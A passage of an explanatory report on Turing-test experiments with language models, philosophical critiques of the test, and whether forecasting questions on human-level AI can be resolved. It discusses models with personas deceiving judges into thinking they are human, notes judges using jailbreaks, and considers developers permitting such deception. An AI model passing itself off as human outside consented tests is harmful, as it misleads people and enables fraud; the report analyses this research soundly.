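Jones and Bergen ran the five-minute experiment twice, first with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and then with 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time, and sent the first message to each. No message could exceed 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, since instant answers would have given it away. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which one was human, how confident they were, and why they chose it.

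GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B each played both with and without a persona, a character assigned in the model's instructions. An older model, GPT-4o, played only without one. The last system was ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. The win rates below come from 1,023 games.

| Machine | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
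| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges couldn't tell a machine from a person, it would win about half its games. Jones and Bergen therefore count a machine as passing when its win rate isn't significantly below 50%. This rule is easier to satisfy in a small experiment, because a real difference may not be statistically significant in a small sample. In an experiment with 20 games, a machine could pass by winning six. LLaMa played 108 games against students, and on a simple statistical test a win rate of 43% would have been enough to pass. Its 45% is a pass, but the students may still have been slightly better than chance at spotting it. GPT-4.5's result with a persona doesn't depend on this leniency, since its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

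A win rate near 50% could also mean that the judges were guessing at random. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, because inattentive judges would have picked it as the human about half the time too. The actual judges did so in only 23% of its games, so most of them were paying attention and could recognise a weak program.

ELIZA still won almost a quarter of its games, which is surprising. Some judges may have been careless, but many explained that ELIZA didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. These judges were comparing the participants with their idea of a modern chatbot, which is polite and helpful, and ELIZA is neither. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 without a persona are far more capable than ELIZA, but they didn't do significantly better in either group. Their usual manner was what the judges expected from an AI.

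### How much the persona mattered

Even without a persona, the models had help beyond the instruction to convince the judge that they were human. They received the rules of the game, news from after their training ended, and facts that a real participant would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses. Adding the persona of a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by 18.

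Jones and Bergen chose this persona after a preliminary study of five sets of instructions and seven models. The choice didn't inflate the win rates, since they come from new games, but a less carefully chosen persona would probably have done worse. This is not a serious problem for forecasters, because a developer who wanted to win the Kurzweil–Kapor bet would try far more than five sets of instructions and could also train a model specifically to imitate people.

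The models evidently knew how a shy 19-year-old types but didn't work out for themselves that typing like one would help. Bergen made this distinction in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he also said the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by displaying knowledge. This limitation wouldn't hold back an entrant in a forecasting question, because none of the rules forbids its developers from telling it how to behave.

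The confederates had no comparable coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. A confederate who gives generic answers like "fine, you?" is easy to beat, so part of GPT-4.5's 73% must be due to confederates who were not very good at seeming human. The expert confederates in Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test should be much harder to beat than students earning course credit.

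The test's format also matters. In an earlier experiment, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each judge talk for five minutes to one participant, either a person or a machine, and say which it was. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%, but they called real people human more often than either. Judges in this format can't compare two participants, and a trusting judge can call everyone human, which a three-party test doesn't allow.

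### What judges asked, and what worked

Most judges relied on ordinary conversation. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% of games, they asked directly whether the participant was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning, including knowledge of current events, in only 12%, although Turing's sample questions were about arithmetic, chess and poetry. Questions about human experiences, which Kapor had expected to expose a machine, were among the least effective, along with questions about the weather.

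The most accurate judges typed nonsense, as Joseph Weintraub had suggested in 1991, or used a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model disregard its instructions. Few judges tried either approach, and Jones and Bergen couldn't tell whether these tactics improved accuracy or better judges happened to use them. An expert panel would certainly try them, but developers also know about them and could train a model to respond to nonsense with confusion.

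Judges mostly gave stylistic reasons for their verdicts, citing the participant's language in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Some could only say that their choice felt right. Judges who reached accurate verdicts were more likely to mention how directly a participant handled questions, or that a participant didn't know something. A person who doesn't know when the Treaty of Westphalia was signed will say so, whereas a model has to feign ignorance. Jones and Bergen quote a judge who chose a participant as the human for not knowing something that "any AI should know".

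Students judged better than the online participants with nearly every kind of question. They asked more about logic and mathematics, while the online participants asked more about emotions and tried to get those they were questioning to say taboo things. But the students' main advantage may have been that they were talking to fellow students, so they could ask about places to eat on campus or the latest slang. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

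An informed test would presumably select people who are reliably good at the task, if such people exist. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy consistently across the two groups, which is some evidence that familiarity with AI is not enough. It is weak evidence about experts, because participants rated their own knowledge and probably few of them had ever studied how models fail.

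The design also couldn't identify an exceptional judge, because each judge met GPT-4.5 with its persona only once and received no feedback between rounds. If one judge in ten could recognise the model every time and the other nine picked it as the human 81% of the time, its overall win rate would still be 73%. A panel of those exceptional judges would catch it every time, but its developers couldn't have predicted this from the average.

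### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen ran the longer games to find out whether five minutes had been too short. 205 Prolific users played 396 games, and nobody could end one early. The typical conversation had 22 messages, compared with eight in the shorter games. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona.

GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models passed, and GPT-5 did marginally better than chance. Jones and Bergen conclude that the earlier passes didn't result from time pressure. Within the longer games, they also found no relationship between the number of messages and the judges' accuracy.

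The extra time may still have helped the judges somewhat. LLaMa's win rate among Prolific users fell from 65% to 56%, with the same persona in both sets of games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could easily be due to chance, but it is less likely that both are. Even with the extra time, judges were right about LLaMa only 44% of the time, which is no better than random guessing.

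GPT-5 won 59% of its games, compared with 76% for GPT-4.5 against the same kind of judges. This doesn't show that GPT-5 was worse at imitating people, since its games were longer and Jones and Bergen had originally chosen the persona because it worked well for GPT-4.5 and LLaMa. If the longer games lowered GPT-5's win rate as much as they seem to have lowered LLaMa's, they would account for about half the difference.

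No one can extend this trend to two hours with any confidence, because its two points, five minutes and 15, are close together and a longer conversation may let the judge do something new. At the pace of the 15-minute games, a two-hour conversation would run to about 176 messages, enough for the judge to return repeatedly to an invented job or childhood. If a model had a 10% chance of an obvious slip in any 15 minutes, it would get through two hours without one only 43% of the time. Kurzweil complained in 2025 that models were poor at maintaining a consistent personality, a weakness that would hardly matter in five minutes but could decide a two-hour test.

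### A three-party test that the model lost

Another team got almost the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo. They argued that none of the experiments that language models had passed was faithful to Turing's instructions, and tried to follow those instructions more closely. They put no limit on the length of the conversation and, as a standard of comparison, had a man imitate a woman, as in Turing's original game. Only one participant mistook the machine for the human.

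The age of the model probably explains much of the conflict. GPT-4-Turbo came out in late 2023, more than a year before GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen note that judges in earlier three-party tests of older language models identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Their judges were right 79% of the time about GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4-Turbo but had no persona. The two bodies of evidence therefore conflict much less than they first appear to, and the striking results all come from later models or carefully written personas.

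Giving the same model a persona can turn a clear failure into a pass, as it did for GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen also cite an experiment in which judges called GPT-4o human 77% of the time when it had a persona, although each judge spoke to only one participant. An older model with better instructions might have done much better with the judges who tested GPT-4-Turbo, and GPT-4.5 might have done badly with poor instructions.

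Time could explain some of the remaining gap. Tripling the game length raised Prolific users' accuracy against ELIZA from 73% to 83%. A gain of that size would take GPT-4o's judges from 79% most of the way to the accuracy others have reported for older models. Unlimited time would also let judges ask good questions that they think of only after six minutes.

Differences between ordinary judges are unlikely to be the main explanation. Students were more accurate than Prolific users by six to 21 points, depending on the machine, but the gap between the judges who beat the older models and those who lost to GPT-4.5 is more than 60 points. Without any effect from the model, the persona or the time limit, a gap that large would require far more skilful judges.

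Running the man–woman game could also have changed the result, because the machine has to match the interrogators' error rate in that game, which needn't be 50%. Jones and Bergen didn't run it, so nobody knows what the rate would have been for their participants. GPT-4-Turbo's single success would fall short of almost any standard.

The obvious next experiment is to give one current model the same persona in both designs. Until somebody does that, a 2023 model's failure is poor evidence about models released two or three years later. It does show that judges with enough time can identify a model that converses fluently, which is useful to know because many people picture only fluent conversation when they hear that an AI has passed.

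### Photographs, colours and eye movements

Some of the forecasting questions also involve images. In October 2026 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study by researchers from Harvard, MIT, Nanyang Technological University and elsewhere that compared people and machines on both language and vision. Harvard D3, the university's institute for digital business research, lists its six tasks:

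- writing a caption for a picture;
- giving a word in association with another;
- holding an open-ended conversation;
- naming the main colour in a scene;
- naming three objects in a picture;
- looking at a picture, with the eye movements recorded for people and generated for machines.

The researchers collected 36,499 responses from 636 people and 37 AI models. They then ran 72,191 tests in which 1,916 human judges and ten automated ones tried to tell which responses came from machines. The tests were meant to measure how humanlike the responses were, not whether they were correct. A machine describing a picture may be accurate and still seem strange if it names an obscure lamp in the corner before the dog in the middle.

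People reading conversations correctly identified 66% of human messages but only 47% of machine messages, according to *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026), a news report on the Russian site SecurityLab. They called the other 53% of machine messages human. If half the messages had come from each source, the judges would have been right about 56% of the time, slightly better than guessing. The figures for picture captions were almost the same, at 67% and 46%.

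Judges recognised machine answers 63% of the time when the task was to name objects and 61% when it was to name a colour. They did worst with eye movements, shown as a sequence of dots on a picture, where they identified the artificial ones only 50% of the time. Few people know what their own eye movements look like, so the judges had little to compare the dots with.

GPT-4o attempted all six tasks without special training for any of them. On a scale where 0.5 means judges couldn't tell its answers from people's, its scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.56. This supports the view that one general-purpose model can imitate people at several different things, which Metaculus's unified system would also have to do. But the vision tasks, such as naming colours, only asked the model to respond to pictures. The "general AI" question also lets a judge demand a photograph, and these tasks didn't test whether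 a model could forge a convincing one.

Fooling judges who only read a conversation can mean little. In one test, such judges called whole conversations between two people human 64% of the time and conversations between two AIs human 57% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. They called 67% of the conversations involving BlenderBot human, a higher share than for real people, although Facebook released that chatbot in 2020, well before the models now used in Turing tests. Judges who only read can't interrupt with an awkward question, so two chatbots can stay on easy subjects indefinitely.

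The researchers then let the judges ask their own questions through a mobile app. The judges asked a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo about family, personal experience and feelings, and identified both correctly in all ten conversations. Guessing would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, so even this tiny sample is good evidence that the judges could tell the model from the person. The model's refusals to answer sometimes revealed it, and its typing speed and the length of its messages were also clues.

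These judges succeeded with the kinds of personal question that did poorly against GPT-4.5, most likely because the model they faced was older and still behaved like an assistant. The researchers repeated the test using LLaMa-3-70B with its safety restrictions switched off, and in 188 tests with 28 people, the judges no longer got everything right. Since both the model and the restrictions changed, it isn't clear how much each contributed. But refusals depend on what developers permit, not on what a model is able to say, so a developer that wanted to enter a Turing test could remove them.

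### When the judges are machines

The forecasting questions assume human judges, and the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet forbid judges to use any help from machine intelligence. That restriction may favour the machine. In the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, Antipov reports, fairly simple programs that looked for patterns in words and sentence structure did much better than people on most tasks. They recognised 72% of machine answers and 90% of human ones in the object-naming task. They also recognised 80% of the artificial eye-movement sequences, while people recognised 50%. The imitations contained consistent errors that people didn't notice.

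Language models make much worse judges. Researchers at Université Paris Cité had seven of them, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, question a hidden participant, either one of 20 human volunteers or another of the models. Each judge could ask up to ten questions and, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, knew that the participants might lie. As participants, the models played once with a brief instruction to act human and once with a detailed persona, a 21-year-old runner who played jazz trumpet and made occasional typing errors.

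The judges caught only three of 49 models with brief instructions and none of the 49 with a persona, according to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026). Those three had given answers that were too neat and structured. With the persona, the models' replies averaged 39 words, compared with 38 for the volunteers. A trader on Manifold had predicted that honest models would have trouble with the test because they would refuse to pretend to be human. Claude did refuse at first, but agreed after the researchers explained that it was for a study.

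These results mostly reflect the judges' habit of answering "human", which they did about 92% of the time. They correctly recognised people in 123 of 140 tests, but also called machines human in 95 of 98. Turing had worried about juries with the opposite habit. A three-party test would have forced each judging model to choose between two participants and shown whether it could detect any difference. The results suggest it would have chosen wrongly, since the judges answered "machine" in 12% of tests with people and only 3% of tests with machines.

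As judges, ChatGPT asked mainly about emotions, memories and relationships, Claude about thinking and reasoning, and Mistral surprisingly often about hobbies, but none of these lines of questioning worked. The models date from the spring and summer of 2025, so newer ones may do better, although a team at Corvinus University in Budapest had reached a similar result.

The simple programs probably did better because they had learned from thousands of labelled answers and could pick up differences that nobody had described. The language models, like most people in the other experiments, relied on their existing idea of how a machine sounds. If so, practice could make human judges better too. Jones and Bergen suggest giving judges feedback on their verdicts and rewarding them for being right, but did neither in their own experiments.

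### From a quarter of an hour to two hours with experts

None of these experiments used spoken conversation, and no published test of a current model seems to combine two hours of questioning with expert judges. In May 2026 Jones and Bergen still listed tests of an hour or more, and tests with specialists in AI or psychology, as future work. The test of GPT-4-Turbo comes closest to the required length because its judges had no time limit, but the model was already old.

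Judging time wouldn't be a great obstacle to two-hour games. The 396 games of 15 minutes took 99 hours of judging, which would cover 49 two-hour games, enough to distinguish a machine that wins half its games from one that wins 30%. Finding suitable people would be harder, since a researcher who knows how current models fail is more expensive than a Prolific user, and Barnett's rules require such people on both sides of the conversation.

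It's therefore uncertain how a leading model of late 2026 would do. The models in these experiments are at least a year old, and Jones and Bergen gave them only written instructions, whereas a developer could train a newer model for thousands of hours against people trying to expose it. But expert judges would begin with the tactics that worked best in the short games, and expert confederates would know how to avoid sounding like a model. The passes so far make it hard to argue that conversation itself is the obstacle. They don't show whether a model can pass the test the forecasters carefully specified, with two hours of questioning by an expert judge.

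The last row of the table gives the standard in Barnett's question, for comparison with the experiments.

| Test | Machine | Conversation | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, short games | GPT-4.5 with persona | Three-party, text, 5 minutes | Students and online participants | Machine won 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | GPT-5 with persona | Three-party, text, 15 minutes | Online participants | Machine won 59% |
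| Jones and colleagues | GPT-4 | One participant at a time, text, 5 minutes | Study participants | Judges called it human 54% of the time |
| Test closest to Turing's instructions | GPT-4-Turbo | Three-party, text, no time limit | Study participants | One participant misidentified it |
| *Nature Human Behaviour*, reading | Various AI models | Finished conversations, no questions | Study participants | Judges called 53% of machine messages human |
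| *Nature Human Behaviour*, live chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Text, judges chose the questions | Study participants | Judges were right in all ten conversations |
| Université Paris Cité | Seven language models | One participant at a time, up to ten questions | The same seven models | Judges called machines human in 95 of 98 tests |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | Any AI | Any media, at least two hours | Experts in AI and its failures | To pass, at least half the judges must rate it above at least 20% of the confederates |

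## Does passing or failing track human-level intelligence?

Forecasters would disagree about whether a machine that beat a panel of experts in a two-hour test was human-level. A system might pass without matching people across the range of intellectual tasks, and this false positive would make a forecasting question resolve too early. A human-level system might also fail the test or never take it, a false negative that would make the question resolve late or never.

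### Style and the limits of judges

The persona that helped GPT-4.5 win its five-minute games consisted largely of limitations. Jones and Bergen told the model never to end a message with a full stop, to keep most replies under five words and not to pretend to know much about the world. A typing delay added about 0.3 seconds per character, so a message of 100 characters took about half a minute. None of this made the model more intelligent. BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* suggested that the pass might depend on conversational style rather than general intelligence.

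Jones and Bergen accept part of this criticism, but argue that superficial tricks alone can't win a three-party game, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person it competes with. This answers the worry that judges will accept anything vaguely human, but winning doesn't show that the machine reasoned well, because in most of the games nobody asked it to.

A judge may fail to tell a machine from a person because there is no difference or because the judge misses it. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these possibilities. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. More than 3,800 judges then compared pairs of answers, one from a person and one from a machine. A simple statistical model, using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors, distinguished GPT-5's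 answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy.

The human judges missed most of these clues. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 0.77 when asked to pick the machine's answer but only 0.27 when asked to pick the human's, although with two answers these are logically the same task. As a judge, GPT-5 scored about 2 on both. A machine can therefore pass partly because human judges fail to notice clues. But the clues they missed were things like dense punctuation, which has little to do with intelligence, so noticing them would not have shown that GPT-5 was unintelligent.

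### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block wanted an argument against the test that didn't depend on gullible judges. He removed the judge and supposed that we could define a sensible reply. Turing's idea then becomes the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Block described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

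Block imagined a machine that could converse sensibly for an hour by looking up its replies. People could type only finitely many conversations in that time, and a huge team of programmers has listed all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. After each of the judge's remarks, the machine finds the listed conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and sends its next line. Because a programmer thought of every reply in advance, Block concluded that the machine itself has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

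A longer test only requires a longer list. Block argued that adding physical tasks doesn't help either, because a robot could also receive only finitely many distinguishable sights and sounds in a given time. If he was right, even Harnad's full robotic test can't prove that a machine is intelligent.

The list would contain far more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block considered a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, and two hours at the same pace would give 10³⁰⁰⁰. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

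Forecasters don't need that claim, because they want to know whether a machine that passes in 2029 will be human-level, and nobody will enter a machine that can't physically exist. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), Shieber calculated how long a conversation a memorising machine could handle. He took an estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits of information and raised it to 10²⁰⁰ to be generous. English carries about one bit per character, so the number of possible conversations roughly doubles with each character. Even with all 10²⁰⁰ bits, the machine could cover only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Shieber reduced the limit to a few seconds in a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*.

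He also considered machines that pass by luck. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in only half of all possible conversations. Its chance of doing so in more than three quarters of a random sample falls exponentially as the sample grows, and is less than one in 10²⁶ for 1,000 conversations. Real tests use far fewer conversations. A session of the Kurzweil–Kapor test guarantees only nine interviews with the computer, and the same machine would have about a 9% chance of responding sensibly in at least seven.

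Shieber's calculation rules out pure memorisation, so no language model can be the machine that Block described, but a mixture of memory and shallow rules remains possible. Block pointed out that people misread questions, get bored and ramble, and a machine only has to do as well as they do. He thought a modest store of prepared conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might be enough. A language model has memorised a vast number of facts and phrases and can also reason, and a short chat doesn't reveal how much it relies on each. A hostile expert with two hours can find out more, for instance by inventing problems that nobody has written about.

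### What two hours of questioning can't cover

Short tests leave plenty of room for tricks. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model, and recognised the model only 60% of the time. Longer questioning by experts should detect machines more reliably. Block noted that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper about AI copies of individual people, reports that experienced judges are better at detecting language models, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from knowing about such models. Still, a machine that beat a panel of determined experts would almost certainly need wide knowledge, sound reasoning and a good memory for what it had said.

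A system that passes the Turing test wouldn't necessarily be able to do a job. Suppose it has a 5% chance each hour of making a mistake it can't recover from. It would get through a two-hour test about 90% of the time, but through a 40-hour working week only about 13% of the time, so an employer would usually have to step in before the week ended.

Learning is also hard to test in one sitting. A language model can follow the rules of a newly taught card game as long as the conversation remains in its input, even if it retains nothing about the game a month later. But a new employee has to retain months of corrections and apply them to cases nobody mentioned.

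A typed test also reveals nothing about physical skill, and a video call reveals little. This matters only if the definition of human-level AI includes manual work, which is why Metaculus's "general AI" question includes a model-car task. A forecaster interested only in intellectual tasks can ignore this gap. The test's omission of lasting learning and long projects is harder to ignore, because most intellectual work depends on them.

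### French's seagulls

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepted that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but objected that intelligent machines would fail. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide to certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on their radar screens. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds would all fail. French thought the Turing test was a test for thinking like a human, just as the philosophers' test is one for flying like a local seagull.

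He expected a judge to expose machines with what he called subcognitive questions, which probe the unconscious associations that people form by living in the world. The judge first asks ordinary people to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, and how good dry leaves are as hiding places or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. People tend to give similar answers without quite knowing why. For example, "Flugly" contains "ugly", but it also recalls "snugly" and "cuddly". The judge then asks both participants the same questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the poll averages.

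French argued that nobody could just ban such questions, because innocent-looking ones about jokes, poems or analogies draw on the same associations. He thought the shape of the body affects these associations too. Someone with eyes on their knees would have different associations with crawling, long trousers and crowded corridors, and a judge could discover this by typing questions.

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied with a program that had no body and only counted words. He used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to find how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress", "accountant" and "bear". The program rated "Flugly" as a name from 1 to 10, giving it 1 for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a comedy film and 10 for a teddy bear, the same order French had given. The evidence was thin, since the actress's rating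 depended on one page and the accountant's on four, and many of the 421 pages matched for "bear" were presumably about bears called Fluffy.

Turney's general idea has held up better than his program. People's associations affect what they write, and language models learn far more from that writing than his program could by counting pages. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) included word association among its six tasks, and judges found it hard to tell GPT-4o's answers from people's on any of them.

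French's scoring rule might now even favour the machine. Suppose an individual's ratings typically differ from the poll average by two points, while those of a model trained on millions of people's writing differ by only one. The model's ratings are closer to the average, so the judge picks it as the human. An expert judge could learn to look for unusually typical answers, but would then be rejecting the machine for a trait unrelated to any lack of intelligence.

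The seagull argument applies beyond French's particular questions, because any consistent difference from people can expose a machine, whether or not the difference is a weakness. Turney agreed with this part of the argument, and thought that a truly alien intellect would certainly fail the test.

### Too capable to seem human

Superhuman ability is one such difference. If a judge asks within a few minutes for a limerick in Welsh, the side effects of an obscure drug and a proof in topology, a participant who answers everything quickly and correctly is obviously a machine. Refusing everything would also look odd, so the machine has to decide what its invented person would know and stick to that for two hours. For example, a machine posing as a nurse could plausibly not know about the Treaty of Westphalia, but it would have to know what a cannula is.

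A trader on Manifold recalled someone's complaint that it would violate the spirit of the 2002 bet if Kapor won because a machine wasn't "dumb enough". The trader disagreed, arguing that Turing and Kapor both knew the test required more than intelligence, and that the extra requirement was deliberate, so that nobody could doubt a machine that passed. This is a reasonable defence of passing as a sufficient condition for intelligence, but it implies that passing isn't a necessary one.

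Defenders of the test can answer that a capable enough system could imitate human limits when asked. The persona experiments support this. Geekweek's *Era podrobionych ludzi. AI pierwszy raz w historii przeszła test Turinga* quotes Jones as saying that advanced models can show the same tone, directness, humour and fallibility as people if given the right instructions. A vastly superhuman system could presumably keep this up for two hours.

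A machine that was only as good as a typical person at every intellectual task, including acting, would probably fail the Turing test, because it would have to pretend to be something it isn't and the human confederates would not. Most adults would fail a similar test if they had to pass as Norwegian fishermen for two hours in front of a panel of Norwegian fishermen, even if they spoke excellent Norwegian.

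### Able to pass but not built to

Block distinguished the capacity to act intelligently from the disposition to do so. An intelligent machine might have the capacity but not use it, for instance because its programming makes it believe that acting intelligently isn't in its interest. A language model could likewise be able to pass a Turing test but refuse to try, as Claude did at first in the Université Paris Cité experiment.

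Developers train their assistants to be honest about being AI, for good reasons. Jones and Bergen warn that models that can pass as people could help with fraud and misinformation. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's worry that the spread of "counterfeit people" might debase real human contact, as fake banknotes debase a currency. A company that sells assistants to schools and offices also gains little by proving that its product can pass as a person.

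But developers choose to train their models to be honest, so this obstacle could disappear quickly. The judges in a Turing test know that one participant may be a machine and have agreed to let it try to fool them. A developer could allow a model to deceive these judges without allowing it to lie to customers, and Claude did agree to take part once the researchers had explained the purpose. An outsider could also adapt a model with downloadable weights, such as LLaMa, without needing the developer's permission. Jones and Bergen point out that further training could make a model permanently behave as it does when given a successful persona. Honesty training therefore seems more likely to delay a pass than to prevent one. The delay could still be long if the leading companies don't want to enter and few others see any benefit in building a model to impersonate a human.

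### Why the bar moves

Judges learn the habits of current models, but these clues can stop working when developers change the models. Zhao and colleagues found that length was the most useful clue for recognising GPT-4's answers, which were much longer than people's. With GPT-5, most of that difference disappeared, and punctuation and typing errors became more informative. Frequent chatbot users were no better than others at recognising GPT-4's answers but were better at recognising GPT-5's, perhaps because the remaining clues take more practice to notice.

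People's idea of what is distinctively human also changes. Jones and Bergen suggest that as computers came to excel at logic and arithmetic, people began to treat social intelligence as the hardest thing for a machine to imitate. They therefore describe the Turing test as "not a static evaluation". Barnett partly accounted for this change in his question by requiring judges who understand contemporary AI and its failures.

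This keeps the test difficult, but it also means that a pass doesn't mark a fixed level of ability. The same model might pass in 2027 and fail in 2030, with no change in its intelligence, because the judges had had three years to study it. Developers would have the best chance of passing if they entered a new model soon after its release, before the judges had learned its habits. A question about the first pass resolves on a single success, so the date may reflect a temporary lead over the judges.

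### Sufficient, necessary or neither

In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. No AI has yet been recorded passing a long Turing test with expert, adversarial judges. *Identity from the Outside*, written in August, describes the successes up to then as text conversations that lasted minutes, with strangers as judges.

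The proof shows that the absence of a pass is weak evidence about the state of AI. Forecasters who had waited for a pass before taking AI's intellectual abilities seriously would not have expected the proof. It doesn't show that the models behind it are human-level, though, because a system could lead the world in mathematics and still be unable to run a small shop.

Passing the strong test isn't necessary for human-level AI, since a human-level system could be a poor actor, refuse to pretend to be human or never be entered. It isn't strictly sufficient either, because a system could talk brilliantly for two hours and be unable to learn a job or finish a month's work. A pass would still be much stronger evidence for human-level AI than the lack of one would be against it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there's a 50% chance that human-level AI will exist by a certain date, and that the chance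 of a recorded pass by then is 20% if it exists and 2% if it doesn't. A recorded pass should raise the forecaster's confidence that human-level AI exists from 50% to 91%, while the absence of one should lower it only to 45%.

The first of those results depends heavily on the 2%. A forecaster who thinks that fluent systems with poor long-term learning could often fool expert judges might put that chance at 10%. A pass would then raise the probability from 50% to only 67%.

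## Can the questions be resolved as written?

Whoever resolves these questions will have to hold a test, or decide that one is unnecessary, and then compare the outcome with criteria written years earlier. Even among ordinary forecasting questions, Metaculus has annulled about 8%, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes an AI system that wrote questions closing within about three months. When a forecaster checked 100 of them, three couldn't be resolved because the data they relied on wasn't available. Questions about the Turing test can stay open for decades, and most have no data source until somebody creates one.

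### Who runs the test and pays for it

The Kurzweil–Kapor bet handles resolution best. Under *A Wager on the Turing Test*, Kurzweil, another committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call for a session. Kurzweil or a committee member who wants one before the final session in 2029 has to find the money, and the foundation can refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions. The caller enters only one computer, so the result depends partly on picking the right model. A final session in January 2029 would also miss anything released later that year. If no computer has passed by the end of 2029, Kapor wins, even if the final session never takes place.

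The Metaculus questions don't name an organiser for the test, so a forecast date depends on both how long it takes until a system could pass and how long it takes until somebody holds a suitable test. If such a test has a 20% chance of being held each year, the median wait is about three years, and a forecaster who expects a capable system in 2027 should answer 2030. On Manifold, one trader asked when the tests would take place and whether some committee held them every year. Another replied that none seemed to be planned.

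Money is probably a smaller obstacle to running the test than motive. If thirty experts each questioned the machine and a confederate side by side for two hours, the test would take 60 hours of judging and 60 hours of the confederates' time. At $200 an hour, that would cost $24,000, which is more than the stake in the 2002 bet but trivial for a leading AI company. Under Barnett's criteria, however, Metaculus's administrators should try to exclude tests with conflicts of interest. A strict administrator might therefore reject a test funded by the machine's developer, the most likely source of the money.

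Some forecasters avoid waiting for a test to be held by asking when a system could pass it. Samotsvety dated AGI to when someone develops a system "capable of passing" its test, and Manifold's "AGI When?" uses the same phrase. This wording is closer to what forecasters want to know, but nobody can look up the date when a system became able to pass a test it hasn't taken.

Both of Metaculus's four-condition questions can accept a developer's statement in place of missing evidence. Metaculus's *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the "weakly general" question, accepts a "confident credible statement" that an existing system meets the criteria. Developers know their systems better than anyone, but they also have a financial interest in selling them. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* compared relying on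 industry experts to asking car salesmen how good the car is.

| Question | Organiser | Can an untested system count? | Who settles doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Long Now Foundation and the bet's committee | No | The committee |
| Weakly general AI | None named | Yes, on the developer's word | The author and two experts he chooses |
| General AI | None named | Yes, on the developer's word or a committee vote | Metaculus's administrators, or the author and two experts |
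| Long, informed, adversarial test | None named | No | Metaculus's administrators |
| "AGI When?" | None named | Yes | Manifold |

### When an institution closes

The weakly general question still depends on the format of a contest that no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* had to reconstruct that format from archived web pages and could not establish how much the judges and confederates knew about each other. This matters because a judge who knows a confederate can expose the machine with one question about a shared acquaintance. The 2002 bet avoids this problem by requiring confederates who are strangers to the judges.

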